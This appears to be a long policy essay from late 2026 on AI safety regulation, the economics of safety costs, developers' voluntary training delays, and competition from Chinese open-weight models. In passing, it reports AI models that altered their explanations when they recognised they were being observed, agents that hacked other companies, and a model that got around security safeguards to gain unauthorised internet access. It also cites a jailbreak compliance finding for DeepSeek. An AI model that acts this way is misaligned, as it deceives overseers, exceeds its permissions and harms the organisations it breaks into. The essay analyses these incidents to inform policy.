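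In the United States, Volkswagen paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, about $7,300 per car, and agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion on buying back cars, compensating owners and funding environmental programmes. By 2020 it put the worldwide cost at €31.3 billion. If cheating was worth $500 a car to Volkswagen in extra sales and cheaper parts, it would still have been worth the risk of the American penalties if the company thought its chance of getting caught was below 7%, and for six years that must have seemed a safe assumption.

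Volkswagen wasn't the only maker to do this. In 1998 seven companies that made about 95% of the heavy diesel engines sold in America settled charges that their engines passed the laboratory test and then switched to a fuel-saving, dirtier setting on the motorway. Truckers buy engines partly on fuel use, so an honest maker would have lost sales even though the rule bound every maker. European carmakers did something similar without necessarily breaking the law, because the rules let them turn down the emission controls to protect the engine. When the same research group tested 15 new diesels on the road in 2014, they emitted on average seven times the European limit for nitrogen oxides.

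An AI model might behave differently under test even if its developer never writes a defeat device. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI's Astra began to recognise when it was being observed and changed its explanations to suit the study. Such behaviour can make a safety certificate worthless even if nobody intends it. For cars, the European Union addressed this problem by adding tests on real roads from 2017. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in ordinary use as well as in the laboratory, which is more expensive and requires access to customers' data.

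### Whether strict rules drive business abroad

A country whose safety rules raise its own companies' costs may lose business to countries without such rules. Environmental economists have looked for this effect for decades. In a 2017 review, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that adopting strict environmental rules before other countries do has measurable short-run effects on trade, jobs, productivity and where companies build plants. The effects are small compared with other influences on trade, and they fall mainly on industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy.

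Some of the best-known estimates are these:

| Study | What it compared | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Greenstone (2002) | American counties under stricter air rules with other counties, 1972–87 | About 590,000 fewer jobs in polluting industries |
| Hanna (2010) | American multinationals more and less affected by the same law | Foreign assets 5.3% higher and foreign output 9% higher |
| Aldy and Pizer (2015) | Predicted effect of an American carbon price of $15 a tonne | Output of the most energy-intensive industries about 1% lower through lost competitiveness |
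| Sato and Dechezleprêtre (2015) | Countries with different industrial energy prices | A 10% wider price gap raises imports by 0.2% |

The jobs in Greenstone's estimate didn't necessarily leave the country, since companies could move to a cleaner county. His figure is therefore weak evidence about foreign rivals, though good evidence that business moves when a rule binds only some places. Later work on Europe's carbon market is more reassuring. Colmer and colleagues (2024) found that French manufacturers covered by the market cut their emissions by about 15% without shrinking or shifting the pollution to suppliers. But those companies received many of their permits free, so they didn't pay the full price of their emissions.

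These studies mostly cover small costs. American manufacturers spend, on average, well under 1% of their sales on controlling pollution, so the estimates are of little use for predicting what happens to an AI developer with a 25% overhead. Factories are also hard to move, whereas customers can switch AI models fairly quickly. The evidence therefore applies best to nearly free measures and gives little support to the claim that costly ones can survive foreign competition.

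The design of a rule may matter more than its size. Car standards applied to every car sold in America, wherever it was made, so makers could not escape them by moving. Most of the studies above concern rules on factories, which apply only where the factory is. A rule on AI could take either form. If it covers every system sold in a market, foreign sellers have no advantage there, though they keep one in other markets. Developers can also respond by holding products back. Tom's Hardware reports a complaint that the EU's law delays access to the newest models for 450 million Europeans.

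### AI laws at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the car rules. It covers general-purpose models on the European market, including those from foreign developers. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations carries this risk. Developers of these models have to evaluate and attack them, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself and, in serious cases, order a developer to withdraw it.

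California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows SB 53 closely. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. The final law has no such ban, and its fines are a tenth as large. Amodei groups Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic also supported, with these two as transparency laws.

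| Rule | Who is covered | What outsiders check | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Any developer on the EU market, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | The Commission can test models and demand access | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible withdrawal |
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | No compulsory test, but developers disclose their use of outside evaluators | $1 million per violation |
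| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | An outside auditor chosen by the company | None |

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million roughly every eight minutes, so California's fine can't make a company keep a costly measure that it would rather drop. The law doesn't require it to, since a company can rewrite a published framework that it finds too expensive, and the fine applies only if it breaks the version in force. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its real safety policy. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that Meta or xAI would find hard to game.

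At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic would face a European fine of up to about $2 billion. If a safety duty cost the company 1% of its revenue, or $680 million a year, breaking the rule would save money unless the chance of the full fine was above a third. If the duty cost more than 3% of revenue, the fine would be too small to enforce it even if detection were certain. The American car fine, at about twice the price of the car, had no such ceiling in practice. The Commission's power to withdraw a model is therefore more important than the fine, just as the EPA's refusal to certify did more than the prospect of a fine to make Volkswagen confess. Nobody knows yet whether the Commission would use this power against a model that European businesses depend on.

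As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, much as Hadfield and Clark proposed, and would give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Developers would then have a reason to volunteer for a costly check, but, as with the earlier proposal, they might choose the most lenient certifier.

The White House Accord is the weakest of these. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and in Gan's model it doesn't reduce what each company gains from racing. Such an agreement can still reassure companies that race only because they expect others to, but it doesn't restrain a company that wants to race whatever others do.

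### Amodei's proposals for binding law

In September 2026 Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. He argued there that regulation of every American frontier company is the most effective way to slow down, because it also covers those unwilling to cooperate. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turned this into five principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* gives the main terms:

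1. Developers would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with "employee-like access".
4. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
5. Models would have to meet safety thresholds before the company could advance them further.

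The waiting period shows most clearly what a common rule adds. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day version on its own. Amodei is proposing a wait four to six times as long for everybody. The race models would predict this difference, but it may also just reflect caution about an untested rule.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability. In his view, complying with the law shouldn't protect a company that failed to take reasonable care. He differs from the original SB 813 on this point.

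Some critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams quotes one, Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but asks who would judge the risk reports and what would happen to a company that failed. He also says the companies haven't given their embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A law could compel that access, but the secrets would be just as valuable, and they could leak in a new way, through evaluators who have worked inside several rival companies.

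### Whether the rules protect incumbents

Other critics think the leading companies want regulation because it would hurt their smaller competitors more. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging startups. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the same charge against the plan to slow development. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that companies shouldn't be allowed to form a "safety cartel", though he accepts that many of the companies' fears are sincere.

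The economics behind the charge are sound, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed and so takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If the paperwork and audits cost $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million and about 0.015% for Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2018 that Facebook had the resources to follow new rules but a company getting started might not, according to Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026). Evidence from Europe's privacy law, which took effect that year, supports his point. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that just after the law took effect, websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15% and the vendor market became 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining relative to other vendors.

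Car emissions rules support the same conclusion. Chrysler complained that uniform standards handicapped smaller carmakers, and the government gave American Motors, which was even smaller than Chrysler, a looser limit on nitrogen oxides for two years.

The usual reply is that lawmakers can exempt small companies. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that Amodei points to the $500 million threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but that startups dispute that it spares them the burden. A training run of 10^26 operations costs on the order of $100 million in rented chips, so a company that can afford one can probably afford an auditor. A startup that builds an app on someone else's model never gets near that compute threshold.

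Amodei's waiting period would also constrain the leading companies most. If it applies only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own version does, a company six months behind could immediately use its latest model for research and catch up. A cartel would be unlikely to ask for that. But the leaders would gain from the testing and auditing rules, which would require every developer to do what Anthropic already does, and Congress could plausibly pass those rules and drop the waiting period.

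Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects for almost the opposite reason to Sacks. He thinks AI needs stricter regulation that the industry doesn't design. He believes Amodei is sincere, but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic and would change if they got in its way. His best argument is that embedded evaluators need the backing bank supervisors have, from a government that requires their presence and can impose heavy fines. Without it, he expects evaluators who earn a fifth of what their hosts earn to end up applying for jobs there, and he compares the plan to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

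In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, and a second team rechecked some of their readings. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

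Changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors was enough, without replacing them or raising the fines. Amodei's November plan addresses part of Karpf's complaint by writing the evaluators into law. But until a public body also assigns and pays them, a developer under commercial pressure can still shop for a lenient one.

The threshold matters for companies that publish their models. SB 53 exempts most developers with little revenue from its heavier requirements, but Amodei's testing plan, as he described it in June, applies to any model above a set amount of compute. A company that gives away a large model could therefore have to pass the tests even if it had almost no income. If passing requires safeguards that users can't remove, the company may be unable to publish the weights, while one that sells access to a similar model would only have to add a filter.

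## What happened when leading developers held back in 2026

No American law required OpenAI or Anthropic to stop training a model in 2026, but both postponed training and kept powerful models off the market. If only nearly free safety measures can last, we would expect the companies to have refused to do this, or customers and investors to have punished them for it. Both companies had also reserved the right to do less if their rivals did.

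### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework specifies which safeguards its models need at each level of danger. Since April 2025, it has let the company loosen those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, tell the public, and judge that loosening the requirements didn't add much to the risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would still have to be stronger than the other developer's.

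The argument for this clause is reasonable. Once a rival sells an equally capable model without filters, an attacker can use that one, and OpenAI's customers put up with refusals that protect almost nobody. But if every developer had such a clause, the rest could cut their safeguards to just above the least careful developer's, and cut them again whenever that developer weakened its own.

OpenAI reserved the right to loosen a safeguard, so it evidently expected the kind of pressure that the strong view describes, but this doesn't show that it loosened one.

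Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its safeguards weren't ready for a model's capabilities. It dropped that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

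This is the best evidence from 2026 for the strong view. A company that markets itself on safety gave up what could have been its most burdensome promise, and an executive cited competition as a reason. As far as outsiders know, though, Anthropic had never had to pause under the old policy, so it dropped the promise before finding out how much keeping it would hurt the company. The new condition is also very close to the third view, that a developer can take on safety measures in proportion to its lead.

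In the same week that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it kept its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and lost the Pentagon as a customer as a result. It may have treated the two commitments differently because a pause would help every rival compete for every kind of customer, while a ban loses only the customers who want the banned use.

### Withheld models and paused training

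In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Most of them would use it for defence. The restriction kept a valuable tool from most paying customers for about two months, until Fable 5, a comparable model with classifiers, came out in June.

OpenAI held back training after security breaches by its own AI. In July it announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In August it began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it delayed training its most powerful models because, Lotz reports, an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access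 to the internet.

OpenAI then halted the rollout of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

A company that cared little about safety might have done some of this too. A model that breaks into other companies' systems exposes its developer to lawsuits and official investigations, and few businesses want an agent that ignores its permissions. OpenAI's pauses therefore served partly to repair a defective product.

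Other developers had the same problem as OpenAI. According to KTVU, Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had hacked three organisations, Meta's Muse hacked another company during a test, and Google reported on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Google disclosed this after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. The Spectre flaws had also affected several chip sellers at about the same time, which made it easier for all of them to accept a slowdown. But AI developers didn't respond together. Google released its Gemini 4 family that autumn, while OpenAI was holding a model back.

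### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision of 30 November is a better test, because Amodei said no incident or specific concern had prompted it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. It also halted the broad release of new frontier models and adopted a 14-day wait before using such a model in research on later models.

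Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers and researchers to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Mathur describes their work in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It is also replacing outside software with its own. Before adopting a major change to its algorithms, it now assesses whether the change would make a model harder to monitor. These assessments could lead it to reject the kind of design that reportedly made OpenAI's Astra cheaper to run.

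The 100 people transferred are only about 2% of Anthropic's staff, which numbered about 5,300 at the end of September, according to Mowshowitz. But they are a larger share of the teams that build models, and the senior leaders among them are probably harder to replace than most employees.

The 14-day wait slows research only slightly unless the new model is much better than the old one, because researchers can keep using the old model in the meantime. If the new model would let them work 10% faster, they lose about a day and a half of work at the old speed. If it would let them work twice as fast, they lose two weeks. The loss is therefore largest for the models that would speed up research most, which are also the models that Amodei most wants people to examine first.

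The delay also affects something that Anthropic told investors it needs. Mowshowitz read the company's filing for its stock market listing and concluded that its core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also concluded that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators, but the delay proved him partly wrong within weeks.

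Amodei called the six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and Chinese models are rarely more than six to 12 months behind. At the pace of progress earlier in the year, the delay amounts to a little under two points on a capability index. It may amount to more now. The research group METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

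Anthropic doesn't seem to have had a commanding lead when it accepted this delay, and its February policy no longer required it to pause without one. It therefore did more than it had promised, nine months after Kaplan explained why one-sided commitments made little sense. This counts against the strong view, and also against a simple version of the third view, in which a developer with a small lead can't risk waiting. But the delay is still only a few weeks long, and a company can resume training whenever it likes.

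### The rise in Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 that day, up 15.9%. According to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investor site, this added about $190 billion to the company's value. If investors had thought that a safety measure with a noticeable cost would lose the company its market, they could have sold their shares, but the price rose.

Other news could explain the rise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. The company didn't confirm them, and some experts thought they were overblown. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* adds speculation that November's revenue had beaten expectations. The shares also joined the MSCI global indices at the close of trading on the same day, so funds that track those indices had to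 buy them regardless of Anthropic's safety policy.

The stock was also only eleven days old and extremely volatile. Anthropic sold the shares at $83, and they fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026) gives a price of $121.04 on 3 December, after a 45.8% rise over five trading sessions, which implies a close of about $83 on 25 November. The shares closed at $91.88 on Friday 27 November, up almost 11% in one session, before Amodei's announcement. They kept rising after it and reached $126.00 on 4 December, when the big chip companies fell by about 8%.

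It is therefore impossible to tell whether investors liked the delay. If the other news alone was worth a 20% rise, the delay cost Anthropic about 3% of its value. But investors can't have thought the delay ruinous. For it to have taken 30% off the company's value, everything else that day would have had to be worth a rise of about 66%.

Anthropic had warned investors beforehand that working under safety constraints might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company also warned them that models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could lead to accidents, government intervention and damage to its reputation.

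Anthropic added that a serious accident with another company's AI could also hurt Anthropic's business by causing a public backlash or sweeping new laws. An investor who believes this has some reason to want safety measures at Anthropic and a stronger reason to want them at every developer. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic also warned that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar measures, which would leave risks that Anthropic's measures couldn't remove.

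Shareholders who opposed the delay couldn't have outvoted the people who chose it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a public purpose, in its case the responsible development of AI. Investors could sell their shares, which would make raising money more expensive and the company less attractive to work for, but Anthropic didn't need money soon. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before it raised $81 billion from its listing.

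OpenAI was in a weaker position. *Anthropic Aktie*, from the same German site, cites a *Financial Times* report that the company set out in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but weak demand forced it to reduce this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It also postponed its own listing to the first half of 2027. One investor who owned shares in both companies called OpenAI the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing, which had given everyone a public price to compare OpenAI's with. The shelved model may also have put some investors off. Anthropic raised its money before it announced its delay, so neither case shows how easily a developer can raise money during a voluntary slowdown.

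### Revenue before and after

Sales are a more direct test than share prices, but the figures for OpenAI come from press reports (*Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch*, 2026), and those for Anthropic's fourth quarter are estimates by the brokerage GF Securities (*Anthropic-Aktie*, 2026).

| What the company held back | Revenue before | Revenue after |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April | $4.7 billion in the first quarter | $11.6 billion in the second quarter |
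| OpenAI pauses training for two weeks, August | $6.7 billion in the second quarter | About $10 billion in the third quarter |
| OpenAI delays training and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | About $10 billion in the third quarter, or $40 billion a year | About $50 billion a year in late November |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, 30 November | About $81 billion a year at the end of October | About $89 billion a year in December (estimate) |

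Revenue rose every time a leading developer held back in 2026. Demand for AI was growing so quickly that a developer could lose a good deal of potential business and still report a record quarter, so the useful comparison is with what the company would have earned otherwise, which nobody can observe. OpenAI's third quarter, which included the August pause, offers a rough check. Its revenue grew 49% that quarter, while Anthropic's grew 47%.

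*The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's revenue in late November was nearly 20% below its internal target, which suggests a target of a little over $60 billion a year. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra could account for part of the gap. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, six days before that decision, so OpenAI had less to compete with until its next version. But companies also miss ambitious targets when nothing has gone wrong, and no one has published an estimate of what the shelved model would have earned.

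OpenAI's revenue probably grew by about a quarter, from an average of $40 billion a year in the third quarter to $50 billion a year two months after the pause. In September Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that the company's recurring revenue was close to $70 billion a year, which would make the later figure look like a steep fall. But OpenAI took in only $10 billion in the whole third quarter, so the Axios figure was either wrong or measured something else.

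The last row of the table can't show the effect of Anthropic's delay, because the postponed model wouldn't have gone on sale for months and the products on sale in December were unaffected. Any lost revenue will appear around the time the new model would have come out. The brokerage's estimates imply that Anthropic's annualized revenue grows by about $8 billion in roughly six weeks. If the delay pushes all of Anthropic's growth back by six weeks, its revenue at any given moment would be about 9% lower than without the delay. That estimate is probably too high, because existing models would keep winning customers and some work on the new one can continue during the wait.

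The halt on broad releases could hurt sooner. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic released nothing new for six months, all its models would be in the older group, which brought in less than a fifth of its revenue that quarter.

Anthropic also has to pay for most of its chips whether or not it trains a model on them. *The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by Mowshowitz, put its cloud computing commitments at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, or around $5 billion to $7 billion every six weeks. Little of that is wasted if Anthropic can use the chips to answer customers' requests or run safety experiments instead. It had been so short of computing hardware that it took a $5 billion charge in the third quarter for buying some at inflated prices, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf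 Rekordhoch*. A developer with more customers than it can serve may therefore lose less from a training delay than the delay's length suggests, and a developer with idle chips would lose more.

### Google's gains

Google released Gemini 4 Neon, a model for programming and long tasks, on 18 November. It scored higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on one index of model ability and cost 25% less. Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026) reports that one Sunday soon afterwards, developers on OpenRouter, a platform that sells access to several hundred models, spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year. Google had 51.5% of the two companies' combined sales, up from about a quarter a month earlier by Zonebourse's account, or about 32% by another.

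Customers had moved within weeks, as Leike would expect where people can change models easily. But this evidence comes from one Sunday on one platform, and Sunday use may reflect the preferences of hobbyists and very small firms more than those of large companies. The same article cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic had 55% of companies' spending on direct access to models and Google had 9%.

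Google's later figures are consistent with this but don't show how much Anthropic lost. NDTV Profit's *Gemini Usage Hits All-Time High, Gemini 4 Neon Crosses 100 Trillion Tokens* reports that customers put more than 100 trillion tokens through Neon within two weeks, and that daily users of Google's coding platform rose by over 60%. Google charges $3 for a million tokens that the model reads and $15 for a million that it writes. At those prices, 100 trillion tokens would bring in $300 million to $1.5 billion, probably near the low end because coding agents read far more than they write. Anthropic was earning about $3 billion every two weeks.

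Customers were responding to a good model at a lower price, not penalizing Anthropic for holding back, since Neon came out twelve days before Anthropic announced its delay. Their response does suggest that in 2027, if the delay leaves Anthropic without a competitor to the next such model, it could lose its position on a platform like OpenRouter within a month. Large companies would probably take longer to leave.

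### Whether Anthropic wanted a slowdown because it was losing its lead

Cynics can also point to Neon's success to explain Amodei's essay. A company has little reason to want a speed limit while it is pulling ahead, but it might want the law to slow its rivals once they have caught up. Anthropic called for binding rules less than two weeks after Neon. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay on the same day as Amodei's, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI was missing its revenue target at the time.

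The dates fit this reading badly if the rival is Google, because Amodei first called for a slower pace in an essay on 12 September, more than two months before Neon came out. They fit better if the rival is OpenAI, which had begun to release Astra nine days before the essay, in a quarter when Anthropic's own models were disappointing users. But Anthropic was earning much more than OpenAI at the time, so it had more business to lose if a new law went wrong.

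The cynical reading also explains the call for legislation much better than it explains the delay. A law would slow Google and OpenAI along with Anthropic, while the delay gives both of them six weeks to get further ahead. A company worried mainly about its position would ask for the law and keep training until it passed. Perhaps Amodei thought lawmakers would ignore a company that didn't follow its own advice. If so, Anthropic delayed its model so that lawmakers would take the company seriously, and it would have less reason to do so again if Congress did nothing.

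Anthropic also faced pressure from safety advocates. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day the shares began trading. Many of the people Anthropic wants to hire share its critics' concerns. Losing them would harm a developer in ways that prices and benchmark scores don't measure, and this may explain the timing of the announcement as well as Neon does.

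For the strong view, Amodei's motives matter less than whether Anthropic keeps the delay when it becomes expensive. In November the company was rich, newly listed and short of chips, and its existing models were still selling well. It has said it will decide in January whether to wait longer. An extension would be stronger evidence than the first six weeks, because by then Anthropic will know better how much ground it has lost to Google and OpenAI.

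## What unconstrained rivals and open-weight models do to costly safety

While Anthropic holds back its next model, anyone can download a Chinese one that is only a few months behind the best American models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai all publish downloadable models, and people who run a copy on their own computers don't have to get past the developer's classifiers or account checks. A developer that pays a safety tax may lose customers to a cheaper or less restrictive model, along with the revenue that pays for the safety measure. Even if every customer stays, the measure may protect nobody because attackers use the other model.

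The two losses don't always occur together. Refusing to help with a biological weapon drives away few customers, but it does little to protect the public once an equally capable model will help.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The difference was 8 points on its index of general capability. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

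For external harm, hacking skill matters more than average ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, estimated that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on short tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

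The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) a few weeks after the model came out. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* added an estimate for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

| Source | Open-weight models | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | The best available | General | About 3 |
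| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January | General | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The gap between GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 depends partly on the test. GLM-5.2 scored 75% to GPT-5.5's 81% on a public programming benchmark, but 42% to 78% on a benchmark that CAISI keeps private. A model can do well on a public test because its training data included the answers, so the real gap in programming may be wider than public scores suggest.

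Even so, the gap is small enough for many buyers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly.

### Customers who leave

Chinese models averaged 11% of American companies' use on OpenRouter in 2025. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that the share stayed above 30% every week from early February 2026 and sometimes reached 46%. By late July it was about 60%, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

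These figures count tokens, and cheap models process more tokens per dollar. If Chinese models handle 60% of the tokens at a fifth of the price, they get only about 23% of the spending. OpenRouter is also a small part of the market, handling about three trillion tokens a day while China alone uses 140 trillion, according to *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly that summer, so the customers it lost to Chinese models can't have been a large part of its business.

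The safety tax explains little of the price gap between Chinese open models and the leading American ones. The Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less, so if an American model costs $10, a Chinese one costs between $1 and $4. If a safeguard with a 25% overhead accounted for $2 of the $10, a developer that removed it could charge $8, still at least twice the Chinese price. Removing a safeguard with a 1% overhead would save about ten cents.

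Open-weight models are cheap partly because any company with enough chips can host them, so hosts compete on price. The developers may earn nothing from those copies. Hindustan Times' *China's Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley* describes companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models and hope to sell other services to the models' users.

Some customers choose open models for reasons besides price. The Singapore bank OCBC built about 30 internal tools on open models from several developers, and can switch when a better one appears. Companies can also adapt an open model and keep confidential data on their own machines, and nobody can withdraw the model once they have downloaded it. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop offering Fable 5 to foreigners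 without an export licence, and that access didn't return until July. A foreign company that had built its product on Fable would have had to find a replacement immediately.

Safeguards sometimes drive customers away directly. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the guardrails on American models blocked the work, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports this as a point in favour of Z.ai's models. Security professionals had made the same complaint about Fable, but Hugging Face had another model it could use.

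### DeepSeek and the government bans

In September 2025 CAISI reported that R1-0528, which it considered DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its refusals, compared with 8% for American models. AI agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's instructions. According to the lemons argument, this kind of independent check should help buyers avoid unsafe products.

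Private buyers mostly didn't react that way. The software company Lindy later moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive told CNBC that the change saved millions of dollars. A company that uses AI to sort email has little reason to care whether the model would also help a criminal.

Governments did restrict their own use of DeepSeek. The Pentagon's IT agency began blocking it in January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and several states followed, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it in February 2025. In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, though it didn't publish the order until October. Contractors who find DeepSeek in their government work must report it within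 three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Private companies can still use it outside government work.

These bans give DeepSeek almost no reason to refuse dangerous requests. According to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, the department's main concerns were that data would reach the Chinese government and that the models might contain malware. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* also lists harmful content among the reasons, but even the best classifiers would not resolve the data concern, because DeepSeek's servers would still be in China.

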